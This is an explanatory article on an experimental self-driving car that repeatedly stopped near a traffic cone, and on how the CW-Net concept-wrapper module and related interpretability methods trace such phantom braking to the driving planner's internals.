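# The self-driving car that braked near a traffic cone, and what CW-Net showed about why

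## What happened at the traffic cone

During trials of CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), an experimental self-driving car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and it stopped at the same place after researchers had removed the cone. CW-Net is a software module that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the self-driving company Motional built to show people in the car what its driving software is responding to. It sorts the scene into types of driving situation with readable names, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", which the researchers call concepts, and shows them on a display while the car drives.

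The car was driving itself on a closed course when it stopped near the cone, and it stopped there again on later passes. The safety driver, a person trained to supervise the test car and take over when necessary, blamed the cone. CW-Net's display showed the concept "approaching stopped vehicle", although no stopped vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone and repeated the drive, the car stopped at the same place.

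In the team's first preprint, a version of a paper made public before a journal accepts it, the people in the car read the display and then removed the cone. Tomov (2026) reverses the order in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, a blog post for Motional. The order makes some difference. If they had already read the display, removing the cone tested one explanation against another while the outcome was still unknown. If they read it only after the second stop, the display explained something they had already seen, which is easier and gives weaker evidence. The preprint is the earlier and fuller account and probably has the order right. Tomov could easily have swapped two steps when compressing the story into a few sentences.

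Tomov also writes that the car's planning software was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data. The second stop alone isn't enough evidence for this, because it shows only that the car didn't need the cone to stop there, not what made it stop.

### The people, the car and the place

The MIT researchers worked at the university's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). The lead author was Eoin Kenny, then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The senior authors were Julie Shah, who directs CSAIL's Interactive Robotics Group, and Momchil Tomov of Motional. The other six authors were Motional staff, including its chief executive, Laura Major. The safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher rode in the car during the tests. Nearly everything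 public about the episode therefore comes from people who built the module or who work for the company that owned the car.

The cone tests took place more than a year before Motional launched its robotaxi service with Uber in Las Vegas, and they used different software. Tomov describes the test car's planning system as an earlier, experimental version that performed competitively but had "notable gaps". Motional (2026) announced in March 2026 that Uber riders in the city could get one of its electric robotaxis. Broderick (2026) reported in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that by early December the company was carrying Uber customers with nobody at the wheel.

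Those gaps were useful for a trial of CW-Net, because a display meant to explain surprising behaviour can only be tested if the car does something surprising. They also limit what anyone can infer from the cone episode, which involved one experimental system on a test course. It does not show how often a Motional robotaxi in service stops for no reason.

Accounts of the location differ slightly. The preprint places the tests on a closed course or private lot, and MIT AeroAstro places them on a private track. Tomov mentions both a private track and public roads around Las Vegas. The two settings probably served different parts of the study. MIT AeroAstro describes online studies in which participants watched real driving situations from Las Vegas roads, and The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* adds that a human was driving the car manually during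 the public-road recordings. None of these accounts places the cone on a public road. A closed course also suits what the researchers did next, which was to repeat the same approach and remove an object between runs. Ordinary traffic rarely allows that.

### Perception, planning and control

The driving software in a car like this one has three parts. The perception system turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as cars and cyclists, each with a position and a speed. The sensors are typically cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The planner uses the list to compute a trajectory for the next few seconds, meaning a path and the car's speed at each moment along it. The control system operates the steering, accelerator and brakes so that the car follows the trajectory.

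The planner in the cone tests was a neural network that scored possible trajectories by how much they looked like human driving. A trajectory that ends in a stop can score highest, so the car can stop without any alarm or emergency.

Sources describe the three parts differently. Motional lists four for its own robotaxis, adding a prediction stage between perception and planning that estimates how other road users will move. MIT AeroAstro describes the planner as processing the camera and lidar data itself, whereas in the preprint a separate perception system does that and passes the result to the planner. The difference matters here because a planner that receives only a list of objects has no camera or lidar data showing the cone or the empty road behind it. If the car behaved as though a vehicle stood ahead, there are at least two possible explanations. Perception may have listed a vehicle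 that was not there, or the list may have been right and the planner responded as it would to a stopped vehicle.

The division may not last in Motional's newer cars. According to Indian Autos Blog's *Motional Targets Fully Driverless Robotaxi Launch in Las Vegas* (2026), the company is moving to a single learned system that combines perception, decisions and control.

### Phantom braking

Engineers and regulators use the term "phantom braking" when an automated car brakes without a hazard that calls for it. While the cone stood beside the car's path, it was debatable whether the stop counted, since an over-cautious car might have had some reason to halt near a cone. Once the cone was gone, the stop clearly fitted the definition.

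The name came into use among car owners. In *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the notice that opened an investigation into Tesla cars, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recorded that consumers often used it in their complaints. The investigation had grown to cover 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022 when the agency closed it on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing document, reports 25,900 incidents after duplicates were removed. Owners had sent 1,182 complaints directly to the agency.

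Typically, a car travelling at highway speed with a driver-assistance feature such as adaptive cruise control on slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane that would have triggered the braking. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not come to a complete stop, and NHTSA identified no collisions. Tesla issued software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

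These were cars with driver assistance, in which a human drives and the software helps. Phantom braking also occurs in robotaxis, where it has hurt people. NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that unexpected hard braking by vehicles of the robotaxi company Zoox had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. In *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Mogg (2026) summarised a review by the news site TechCrunch of workplace-safety records from 2024 and 2025, which found whiplash and sprains among test drivers. A driver testing for the robotaxi company Waymo in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

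The Motional car stopped at the same spot near the cone run after run, so the researchers could change something and see whether the car still stopped. Tesla owners, by contrast, told NHTSA that their cars' braking could come at random.

### Why a stop does not reveal its cause

A person watching a car brake sees the braking but not its cause. The perception system may have reported an object that wasn't there, and the planner may have responded correctly to that bad information. The planner may also have received an accurate list of objects and still planned a stop. Or something outside perception and planning may have applied the brakes. Mogg describes "nogo" events, in which a vehicle halts because its autonomous systems have shut down over an internal fault. To a passenger, such a halt could look much like a response to debris on the road.

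The Zoox case shows that investigators need more than the sight of the braking to explain it. NHTSA worked from data it requested from the company on hard-braking events that the driving software had commanded. Zoox's recall then described the fault in two ways that a cyclist behind the car could not have told apart: the software may have reacted over-cautiously, or it may have wrongly anticipated a collision.

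In an even clearer example from the Motional tests, the car regularly stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed it was responding to the cyclist correctly. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but according to The Rundown, the team had not configured the experimental planner to use information about cyclists. MIT AeroAstro reports that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because a separate emergency-braking procedure activated when it got too close. Nothing in the car's motion up to that point had given the driver cause to worry.

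In both cases the driver had the wrong mental model, a person's working idea of how a system behaves and why. People form such models of any machine they use often, usually without noticing, and judge them by whether the machine does what they expect. That is a weak check when two models predict the same behavior. "The car stops for the cone" and "the car stops here as it would for a stopped vehicle" led to different predictions only once the cone was gone. Until then, both predicted a stop at that spot, and each stop seemed to confirm whichever one the driver already believed.

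A safety driver who wrongly believes that cones stop the car will be alert near cones and relaxed elsewhere, and so unprepared when the car next stops unexpectedly away from a cone. The team therefore judged CW-Net largely by whether people who saw its concepts could better predict what the car would do, both on the track and in the larger online studies.

### Publication history

The team posted its first preprint in November 2024 and revised it in December 2025 and June 2026. *Nature* published the study on 2 September 2026. MIT announced it the same day in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026), and Tomov's account for Motional has the same date.

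The detailed figures below for the cone drives, the planner and CW-Net come from the first preprint (November 2024). The study published in *Nature* differs from that preprint, so some of them probably don't match the article.

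## How the planner decides to stop

The planner in the cone tests worked in a loop. On each pass, it compared 146 possible trajectories and sent on the one with the highest score. It had no separate command for braking. The car stopped if a trajectory that ended in a stop kept scoring highest, or if a later part of the system overrode the planner's choice. In the first preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) divide the planner into four parts, labelled H, G, E and R.

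### From the scene to 146 candidates

The planner starts from the scene context, s, which is a symbolic description combining the perception system's list of objects with the car's own state, the map and the route. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes this input for an earlier planner of the same family. Each road user has a type, size, position and speed. The map includes lane centre lines, road boundaries, crosswalks, traffic lights and speed limits.

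The scene encoder H condenses s into h, a list of numbers that summarises the scene. The team used an existing neural network, HiVT, which Zhou, Ye and colleagues had designed to predict how every road user in a scene will move. It first takes each road user separately and relates its recent movement to the neighbours and lanes around it, out to 50 metres in most of the *HiVT* experiments. A second stage links these local summaries, so a car far up the road can affect the forecast for one close by. HiVT then produces several possible futures for each road user. Motional's planner adds three futures for the self-driving car to its list of candidates.

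HiVT uses the past tracks of moving road users and segments of lane, and a traffic cone is neither. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) lists cones among the object types in nuPlan, Motional's public driving dataset. But an object can be on the perception system's list without affecting the planner's scores, as happened with the cyclist. Kenny and colleagues do not list the object types that reached the scoring network. If cones were not among them, the cone could have stopped the car only by some other route, such as the perception system mistaking it for a vehicle.

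The trajectory generator G supplies the other 143 candidates, using fixed rules instead of learned ones. It takes a set of target points along the route and computes the smoothest trajectory to each, meaning the one with the least jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The car slows or stops on a trajectory to a nearby target and speeds up on a trajectory to a distant one.

Motional's engineers later replaced this kind of generator. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *TreeIRL* that most of its trajectories accelerate or brake too much for the scene, and that sometimes none of them is suitable. This matters for the cone case because the rest of the planner can only choose from the trajectories it gets. If every trajectory that keeps the car moving is bad, the planner can choose a stop because the alternatives are worse. The newer planner finds its candidates by simulating many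 sequences of actions and concentrating on the promising ones, and the team tested it over more than 500 miles of driving around Las Vegas.

### Choosing the winner

For each candidate trajectory τᵢ, the scene-trajectory encoder E combines the trajectory with h and produces zᵢ, a list of numbers that stands for that path in that scene. The reward layer R turns zᵢ into a single number, the reward rᵢ. The planner then picks the candidate with the largest reward:

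rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ)), for i = 1, …, k

τ̂ = τⱼ, where j = argmaxᵢ rᵢ

The subscript i numbers the candidates, and k is how many there are, here 146. "Argmax" gives the number of the candidate with the largest reward, written as j in the second line. The hat on τ̂ marks the trajectory that the planner outputs.

The planner chooses the trajectory with the highest reward, however small the margin. If driving on scored 2.0, slowing down 1.8 and stopping 2.1 (invented numbers), the planner would choose to stop, just as it would if stopping scored 20. Stopping doesn't have to reach a set threshold, so a small change in how the network encodes a scene can be enough to make the planner choose it over driving on.

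A single odd plan would hardly be noticeable in the car's motion, though. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) reports that planning on Motional's test cars ran ten times a second. Braking from 18 kilometres per hour at a firm 2.5 metres per second squared takes two seconds, or about twenty planning cycles. If the planner caused the stop at the cone, it must have kept choosing trajectories that slowed the car during a good part of the approach.

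An engineer who saved every value from the cone drives could see how far the stop's score was ahead of the others, but not why, because the numbers in zᵢ have no names. CW-Net puts its named concepts between E and the final score.

### What the reward measures

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward and the software learns behaviour that earns it. This is awkward for driving because it is hard to write a formula for when a gap is comfortable or a stop too abrupt. Phan-Minh and colleagues describe engineers tuning such formulas by hand and finding that an improvement in one area makes driving worse in another. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates the reward from recordings of good behaviour, on the assumption that some unwritten reward explains that behaviour. Kenny and colleagues trained their planner this way on 80 hours of driving by human experts.

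The 2022 planner shows how the training works. The software takes one moment from a recording and generates candidate trajectories for it. It finds the candidate closest to what the human driver actually did next, leaving out any that might be unsafe, and calls it τ*. It then adjusts the network so that τ* scores higher than the rest. To do this it converts rewards into probabilities:

P(τ*) = exp(r(τ*)) / Σ exp(r(τ))

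The sum runs over all the candidates, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every term positive and gives candidates with higher rewards a higher probability. With the invented scores above, the stop gets a probability of 38%. Training raises this probability if the human driver stopped at that moment and lowers it if the driver kept going.

Most driving is routine, so routine moments could outweigh rare ones in training. To prevent this, the training uses a focal loss, which multiplies the penalty for each moment by (1 − P(τ*))², where P(τ*) is the probability the network gives the target trajectory. The penalty falls to a hundredth of its normal size when that probability is 90%, and to a quarter when it is 50%. The planner in the cone tests kept the focal loss.

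A reward for driving like a human does not measure safety directly, or whether there is a reason to stop. People in city traffic stop often. In the 2022 dataset, recorded in the centre of Las Vegas, the car stood still throughout 29% of 182,032 eleven-second scenes and was approaching a stopped vehicle in about 8%. The 80 hours of driving used to train the later planner may have had a different mix, but city driving data will include many scenes in which the human driver stopped.

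The planner can also meet scenes unlike any in its training recordings. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a different learned planner only on Las Vegas data and ran it in simulation in four cities. When the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, it scored 0.57 out of 1 in Las Vegas, 0.49 in Boston, 0.39 in Pittsburgh and 0.23 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. A nearly empty private course may well differ more from a busy city street than Boston's streets differ from those of Las Vegas. Nobody has published a comparable score for the cone planner on its test course, so these results are only a reason to suspect that the unfamiliar setting affected it.

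### The original DriveIRL planner

DriveIRL, the 2022 planner from Phan-Minh and colleagues, usually generated 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter then removed the dangerous ones, and a small network scored the rest.

The filter tested each candidate trajectory against a simple hypothetical. It assumed that every other vehicle would brake hard, and that the car would follow the candidate for one second and then brake firmly too. It rejected the candidate if the gap to whatever was ahead ever fell below 1.5 metres. On the Las Vegas Strip, the car without the filter drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it. The distances are too short to say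 much about how often either version went wrong.

The scoring network used six hand-designed measurements: the time to a predicted collision, the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, the jerk, the sideways acceleration, the fit with the car's movement over the past second, and the speed limit. Each produced its own score, and the reward was a weighted sum of the six scores. Because the network mixed the measurements before scoring them, each score could also reflect the other measurements, but an engineer could still see whether "vehicle ahead" or "speed limit" had contributed most to the reward.

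The version used in the cone tests kept the general design but changed most of the components. It combined the new generator's 143 smooth trajectories with the three from HiVT, and scored them all using HiVT's summary of the scene instead of the six measurements. The team could no longer see a separate score for the vehicle ahead. This version was also trained on 80 hours of data, down from roughly 556, and the preprint gives no reason for the reduction.

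Kenny and colleagues do not mention whether they kept the safety filter. If they did, it could have produced a stop by removing the moving candidates before R scored them. But the 2022 filter checked only the gap to a tracked object ahead, so on an empty road it would not have removed any candidates unless the perception system had reported something there.

### From the chosen trajectory to the brakes

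The winning trajectory passed through Lab2Car before reaching the control system. Heim and colleagues wrote this software so that Motional could test experimental planners on real cars. An experimental planner may propose a path that is uncomfortable, unsafe or physically impossible to drive, so Lab2Car treats the path as a rough sketch and computes a new trajectory from it.

It first fits a smooth curve through the points of the sketch. It then sets limits on how far the car may move to either side of the curve, using the map and the predicted positions of other road users, and on how far along the curve the car may be at each moment. Finally, it applies model predictive control, a method that computes the best sequence of actions over the next several seconds within those limits and repeats the calculation as the car moves. The result follows the sketch where the limits allow.

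The limits can stop the car even when the planner's trajectory would keep it moving. If the drivable corridor narrows to less than 2 metres, Lab2Car sets a point on the curve that the car may not pass. The "Map" setting takes its limits from the map alone and ignores other road users. The more cautious settings also set such a point when a road user is within 2 metres of the curve. The "Stay-behind" setting, in addition, keeps the car behind anyone predicted to cross its path.

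Heim and colleagues showed how much the setting matters in tests of another learned planner, Urban Driver. On a private track with the Map setting, the planner twice failed to stop for a vehicle ahead, and the safety driver had to take over. With the Stay-behind setting, the same planner stopped safely in the same scenarios. In simulation, switching from Map to Stay-behind cut front collisions from 0.063 to 0.010 per run and the average distance travelled per run from 214 metres to 112.

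Heim and colleagues recommend comparing the planner's sketch with the final trajectory to see what the wrapper has changed. It would help to know which setting the cone tests used. A nonexistent vehicle on the perception system's list could have stopped the car under Stay-behind whatever trajectory the planner chose, but under Map it could have done so only through the planner or a later safety system.

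The car also had built-in rule-based safety systems that could overrule the learned planner, and these had stopped it for the cyclist. Kenny and colleagues say little about the rules, such as how close an object must be before the car brakes.

### How the planner drove in simulation

Before the road tests, the team ran the planner on recorded scenes from nuPlan. They used closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated car follows the planner's trajectory, so the planner's errors affect what happens next. In an open-loop test, the car follows the human's recorded path whatever the planner proposes, and the score depends only on how closely the proposals match that path. The two tests give very different results for planners that learn by imitation. In Karnchanachari and colleagues' benchmark, Urban Driver scored 0.90 in the open-loop test, while a simple rule that keeps a safe distance from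 the car ahead scored 0.30. In closed loop, with other vehicles reacting, the simple rule scored 0.76 and Urban Driver 0.67, because small errors had led Urban Driver into situations that its training data did not cover.

Kenny and colleagues report these results for their planner without CW-Net:

| Type of scene | Runs | Progress compared with the human driver | Runs free of at-fault collisions | Deviation from the human driver at 5 seconds |
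|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 968 | 94% | 91% | 0.78 m |
| Slowing from high speed | 1,099 | 99% | 94% | 0.93 m |
| Starting from standstill | 919 | 74% | 80% | 1.25 m |

An at-fault collision is roughly one that the car could have avoided by slowing down. The original planner had one in 181 of 919 starts from standstill, so it avoided them in about 80% of runs. The preprint's text gives 81%, which matches the version with CW-Net. The planner also set off about 3.5 seconds later than the human did. Over-caution can't be the whole explanation, since a planner that was only overcautious would have fallen behind without colliding so often.

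Tomov and colleagues describe a training problem that may account for the late starts. A driver waiting in a queue moves off when the light turns green or the car in front pulls away, but the network has to learn from a moment before either has happened. Two almost identical training scenes can therefore have opposite outcomes, with the human staying put in one and soon driving away in the other. Urban Driver had a similar weakness on the private track, where it repeatedly got stuck after stopping, and Heim and colleagues kept it off public roads.

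The team call their planner's results competitive with the top entries in the public nuPlan challenge, but the comparison is hard to check because they report separate measures instead of the overall score that ranked those entries. The low figures also concern starting to move, so they are better evidence about a car staying stopped than about a car stopping. When following a lane, the planner covered 94% of the human's distance, but a stop at one spot on one test course could easily be missed in an average like that.

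### Where a stop can begin

A stop can begin at any of several points between the sensors and the brakes, and the car's logs would differ in each case.

- In the perception system, the map or the route: s contains something that calls for a stop, such as a vehicle that isn't there.
- In the trajectory generator: s is correct, but none of the trajectories that keep the car moving suits the scene, and a stop wins for lack of anything better. The team traced one phantom-braking event, separate from the cone case, to the generator.
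- In the safety filter, if the tested version had one: suitable moving trajectories exist, but the filter removes them before scoring.
- In the encoders or the reward layer: s is correct and good moving trajectories reach the scoring stage, yet a stop gets the highest reward. The logs would show that this had happened. They would not easily show whether H, E or R was responsible, because h and zᵢ are lists of unnamed numbers.
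- In Lab2Car: the winning trajectory keeps moving and the wrapper's final trajectory stops.
- In the rule-based safety systems: Lab2Car's trajectory keeps moving and a rule applies the brakes anyway, as with the cyclist.
- In the control system or at the pedal: the brakes go on although neither the final trajectory nor a safety rule called for them, because of a fault or because the safety driver pressed them.

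## How CW-Net turns the planner's scoring into named concepts

The team replaced the reward layer R with two new networks so that named concepts connect zᵢ to the reward. A classifier, C, turns zᵢ into a list of concept values, and a new reward layer, R′, scores the trajectory from those values alone.

### Replacing the reward layer

For each candidate trajectory τᵢ, the modified planner works as follows:

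1. E produces zᵢ, exactly as in the original planner.
2. C turns zᵢ into cᵢ, which holds one number between 0 and 1 for each concept.
3. R′ turns cᵢ into a reward.
4. Once all 146 candidates have a reward, the planner picks the one with the largest.

In symbols, the two new steps are:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ)

r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The original planner computed R(zᵢ), and the modified one computes R′(C(zᵢ)). R′ receives only the concept values, so two trajectories with the same values must get the same reward. The team call the explanations causally faithful because the planner computes its scores from the same concepts that appear on the display. Tomov contrasts this with systems that generate explanations in ordinary sentences, which can be easy to understand but wrong.

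The team froze H, G and E, so training changed only C and R′. C can use only what the original encoder put into zᵢ, not camera images or a list of objects. The cyclist test shows why this limitation is useful. zᵢ contained nothing that C could use to detect a cyclist. A classifier working from the cameras would probably have recognised the cyclist and shown "close to cyclist", making the safety driver even surer that the planner was responding.

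C produces a separate list of concept values for each of the 146 candidates, because each zᵢ combines the scene with one trajectory. Within a single scene, a concept such as approaching a stopped vehicle can therefore have different values for a trajectory that continues straight toward a parked van and one that turns off before it. According to MIT AeroAstro, the explanation comes out together with the trajectory, so the display presumably shows the values for the winning candidate.

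### The concepts

Each concept either applies to a situation or doesn't. The first dataset that the team used for CW-Net included these two:

- ASV, "approaching stopped vehicle": the car is moving towards a vehicle that is standing still.
- CLOSE: the car is within 3 metres of another vehicle.

Several concepts can apply at once. Judging by their names, a car pulling up behind a queue is in ASV from some way back, in both ASV and CLOSE for the last 3 metres, and only in CLOSE once it has stopped. A car squeezing past a row of parked vans could be in CLOSE the whole time, with no reason to stop.

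CLOSE is defined by a sharp cutoff at 3 metres, but its concept probability has no such cutoff. A value of 0.6 is C's estimate of how likely the label is to apply, not a distance, and it can be wrong.

CW-Net can describe a scene only with the concepts on its list. If the planner responds to something not on the list, that information can reach R′ only through one of the listed concepts, and the display will show it under that concept's name. If the list had no concept for cones, a reaction to a cone would have to appear under another name. Rountree, Verma and colleagues present a successor to CW-Net from Shah's laboratory in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026). They explicitly assume that the list captures the key factors behind the model's outputs, which is a strong assumption for a planner whose behaviour still surprises the people testing it.

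### Training the new layers

C and R′ learn from two penalties, which engineers call losses. The concept loss compares C's values with the correct labels. In the usual formula for yes-or-no labels, y is 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it doesn't, c is the value that C gives, and the penalty is

−[y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]

If the car really is approaching a stopped vehicle, an ASV value of 0.7 costs 0.36 and a value of 0.1 costs 2.30.

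The trajectory loss compares the choice that R′ makes with the original planner's choice. It is high when R′ gives a poor score to the trajectory that R would have picked. Training minimises the average of the two losses:

L = ½ (L_concept + L_trajectory)

CW-Net needs both losses. The concept loss trains C to name situations accurately, but it doesn't train R′ to drive. If the trajectory loss were used alone, R′ could still learn to drive well, but C's outputs might not match their names. For example, C could encode the curvature of the road under "close to cyclist".

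The trajectory loss makes CW-Net copy the planner, including its mistakes. This is deliberate, because a module that drove better than the planner near the cone would not help explain why the planner stopped there.

Accounts differ on how much data the team used. MIT AeroAstro gives 130 million examples of scenes, each with several labelled concepts, whereas the first preprint's figures range from 70.5 million to 423 million examples. The published study may have used a different dataset. It is also unclear what counts as one example. At ten scenes a second, 130 million separate scenes would take about 3,600 hours of driving, and the planner learned from only 80 hours. Counting every candidate trajectory as an example fits better, because 80 hours at that rate, with 146 candidates per scene, comes to about 420 million, close to the preprint's highest figure. If that guess is right, there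 were far fewer distinct driving moments than any of these totals.

### How closely CW-Net matched the original planner

Tomov puts the difference in driving performance between R′ and the original planner at less than 1%. In a more direct comparison, R′ picked the same trajectory as the original planner in the same scene about 94% of the time. Some of the mismatches probably made little difference on the road, because many of the 146 candidate trajectories are very similar, and braking slightly earlier or later counts as a different trajectory.

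But 94% is an average, and most driving is routine. At ten planning cycles a second, the other 6% comes to 36 different choices a minute if they are spread evenly. They could instead cluster in unusual scenes where the top rewards are close together, such as, perhaps, a nearly empty test course with one cone. Because R′ chooses the trajectory, the display explains the modified planner, and the original might not have stopped at the same place. The team could check this with little effort by feeding the recorded zᵢ values to R and seeing which trajectory gets the highest reward.

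If the concept values were yes-or-no answers, too many candidates would tie for R′ to match R this well. Graded values separate the candidates but risk leakage, in which a value carries information beyond what its concept's name describes.

### An invented example

The following numbers and formula are invented to show how a concept can decide between stopping and driving on. Suppose a planner has two concepts, ASV and STOPPED, where STOPPED is high for a trajectory that leaves the car standing still. Its reward layer uses this formula:

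reward = ASV × STOPPED + (1 − ASV) × (1 − STOPPED)

The formula rewards stopping when a stopped vehicle is ahead and rewards moving when none is. The planner has two candidates, a stopping trajectory with STOPPED at 0.8 and a continuing one with STOPPED at 0.1. If C puts ASV at 0.7 for both, the rewards are

stopping: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

continuing: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

and the car stops. If C puts ASV at 0.1, they become

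stopping: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

continuing: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

and the car drives on. In this example the choice flips when ASV passes 0.5. Nothing in the calculation checks whether a vehicle is really there, so an ASV value of 0.7 has the same effect on an empty road as behind a parked lorry.

The multiplication matters because if the reward were a weighted sum of the concepts, an ASV value shared by both trajectories would change both rewards by the same amount and would not affect which one is chosen. ASV can affect the choice only if it differs between the trajectories or the reward layer combines it non-additively with something that does.

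The example also shows that displaying a single concept doesn't reveal how much it affected the reward layer's output. A passenger who sees ASV at 0.7 learns only the value that went into the layer, and would see the same display if R′ gave ASV almost no influence. Tomov's statement that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it" is stronger than the design supports. R′ uses all the concepts together, the outcome depends on the other candidates, and later systems can brake without using R′, as happened with the cyclist.

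### The parallel variant

In a parallel variant of CW-Net, the original reward layer R stays in place and chooses the trajectory. C reads the same zᵢ but feeds only the display:

rᵢ = R(zᵢ) decides the driving

cᵢ = C(zᵢ) appears on the display

With this arrangement, the car drives exactly as it did before, so the 6% of choices that changed are no longer a concern, and the display describes the original planner instead of a close copy. It would also pass a safety review more easily, since a fault in C could not affect the brakes.

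The drawback is that zᵢ contains a great deal of information about the scene, so C could correctly extract a fact from it that R doesn't use. Rountree and colleagues give the example of a "passenger pickup" concept that becomes active without affecting what a self-driving car does. In the cone case, a parallel display could have shown ASV while R stopped the car because of some other pattern in zᵢ. In the version with R′, any such pattern can affect the reward only through the concept values.

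A person in the car could not tell from the display which version was running. MIT AeroAstro and Tomov both describe the version in which the concepts determine the choice.

### How much the active concepts contribute

Even when every decision passes through the concepts, the ones that apply to the scene may not account for most of the decision. Rountree and colleagues measured this for CW-Net's architecture on two simulated tasks. In one, an aircraft follows another, and either "lead pursuit" or "lag pursuit" always applies, along with either "climb" or "dive". The other is CarRacing, a driving game viewed from above, in which exactly one of "left", "right" and "straight" applies.

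The researchers matched similar situations that differed in one concept, such as a climb and a dive, and swapped the concept values between them one group at a time to measure how much each group changed the output. CW-Net recognised the concepts with at least 90% accuracy, yet the concepts that applied accounted for only 50% of the effect in the aircraft task and 33% in CarRacing. These shares are what we would expect if every concept had equal influence, whether or not it applied.

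Absent concepts can reasonably have some influence. In the invented example, the car drives on because ASV is low. But for an absent concept, Rountree and colleagues counted the effect of changes in its value while it stayed absent. A slight shift in the value of "dive" should not change how an aircraft flies when it is climbing in both situations.

CW-Net's successor, CCW-Net (Causal Concept Wrapper Network), gives each concept a list of numbers, up to 16 in these tests, instead of one. The numbers define an arrow whose length indicates whether the concept is present and whose direction can hold details such as how steep a climb is. Training pushes the arrows for absent concepts towards zero length, where they add nothing to the output, and penalises the network when absent concepts influence the output anyway. This raised the present concepts' share of the output to 94.5% for the aircraft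 and 89.8% in CarRacing.

It does not fully solve the problem. The CarRacing version, which used one number per concept, had a control error of 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, although both got round the track. When the researchers added a placebo concept to the aircraft task, it accounted for 36% of the effect.

None of these experiments used Motional's planner, which scores whole trajectories and has a different list of concepts, so the 50% and 33% can't be applied to the cone drives. They are still a good reason to take the same measurement there. The team's claim of causal faithfulness is about which numbers enter the calculation. CW-Net satisfied that claim in both tasks, even though half or more of the effect came through concepts that did not apply.

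### Prototype-wrapper networks

The idea of leaving a trained network unchanged and replacing only its last layer with a readable one comes from an earlier paper that shares two authors with CW-Net. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced the prototype-wrapper network, or PW-Net, for software agents that learn by trial and error. A prototype is an example situation that stands for a type of action, such as a picture of a sharp left bend for "steer left". The wrapped agent must choose its action by comparing the present situation with the prototypes.

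Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula. The strength of action i is a weighted sum of similarities between the encoded situation z and the prototypes p for that action:

a′ᵢ = Σⱼ W′ᵢⱼ · sim(zᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

sim(z, p) = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)], where d = z − p

Here j indexes the prototypes, W′ contains weights that the researchers set by hand, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When ε is 0.001, the similarity is 6.9 for an exact match, 0.7 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 10, so only close matches have much effect.

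Wrapping the agents hardly reduced their performance. In CarRacing, PW-Net with prototypes chosen by people earned an average reward of 220.7, compared with 219.6 for the original agent, but a version that learned its prototypes during training earned −10.2. Vamshi and Yang then automated the choice of prototypes and got 220.9. They also showed these prototypes to 25 people and gave another 25 no explanation. Both groups judged the car's safety about equally well on familiar tracks. On altered tracks where the car failed, the group with prototypes rated its safety more accurately, while the other group tended to overrate it.

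CW-Net keeps the frozen network and the new final layer, but replaces similarity to an example with the probability of a named concept. Names suit a moving car better because a driver can read "approaching stopped vehicle" at a glance, but would need longer to work out what a picture of a past scene has in common with the road ahead. However, Vamshi and Yang point out that concept methods need a vocabulary fixed in advance or a dataset with concept labels, and that they don't tie an explanation to a concrete example a person could inspect.

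### Concept bottleneck models

The named concepts come from another line of research, on concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts a fixed set of concepts from its input and then computes its answer from them. The 2020 version that Rountree and colleagues use for comparison identifies birds. It estimates 112 attributes, such as "has yellow belly", and uses them to choose among 200 species. A person who disagrees with the result can look for the wrong attribute, correct it and see whether the predicted species changes.

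CW-Net has the same arrangement, with trajectories in place of species, but the team added it to a finished planner instead of training the whole network around the concepts. This makes it practical for a company that has already invested in a planner, but the concepts have to fit an encoding that the planner learned for a different purpose.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that a value that predicts a concept well may also hold other information, a problem called leakage. They therefore dispute the implication of the word "bottleneck" that only the concepts pass through.

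### Other concept-based driving models

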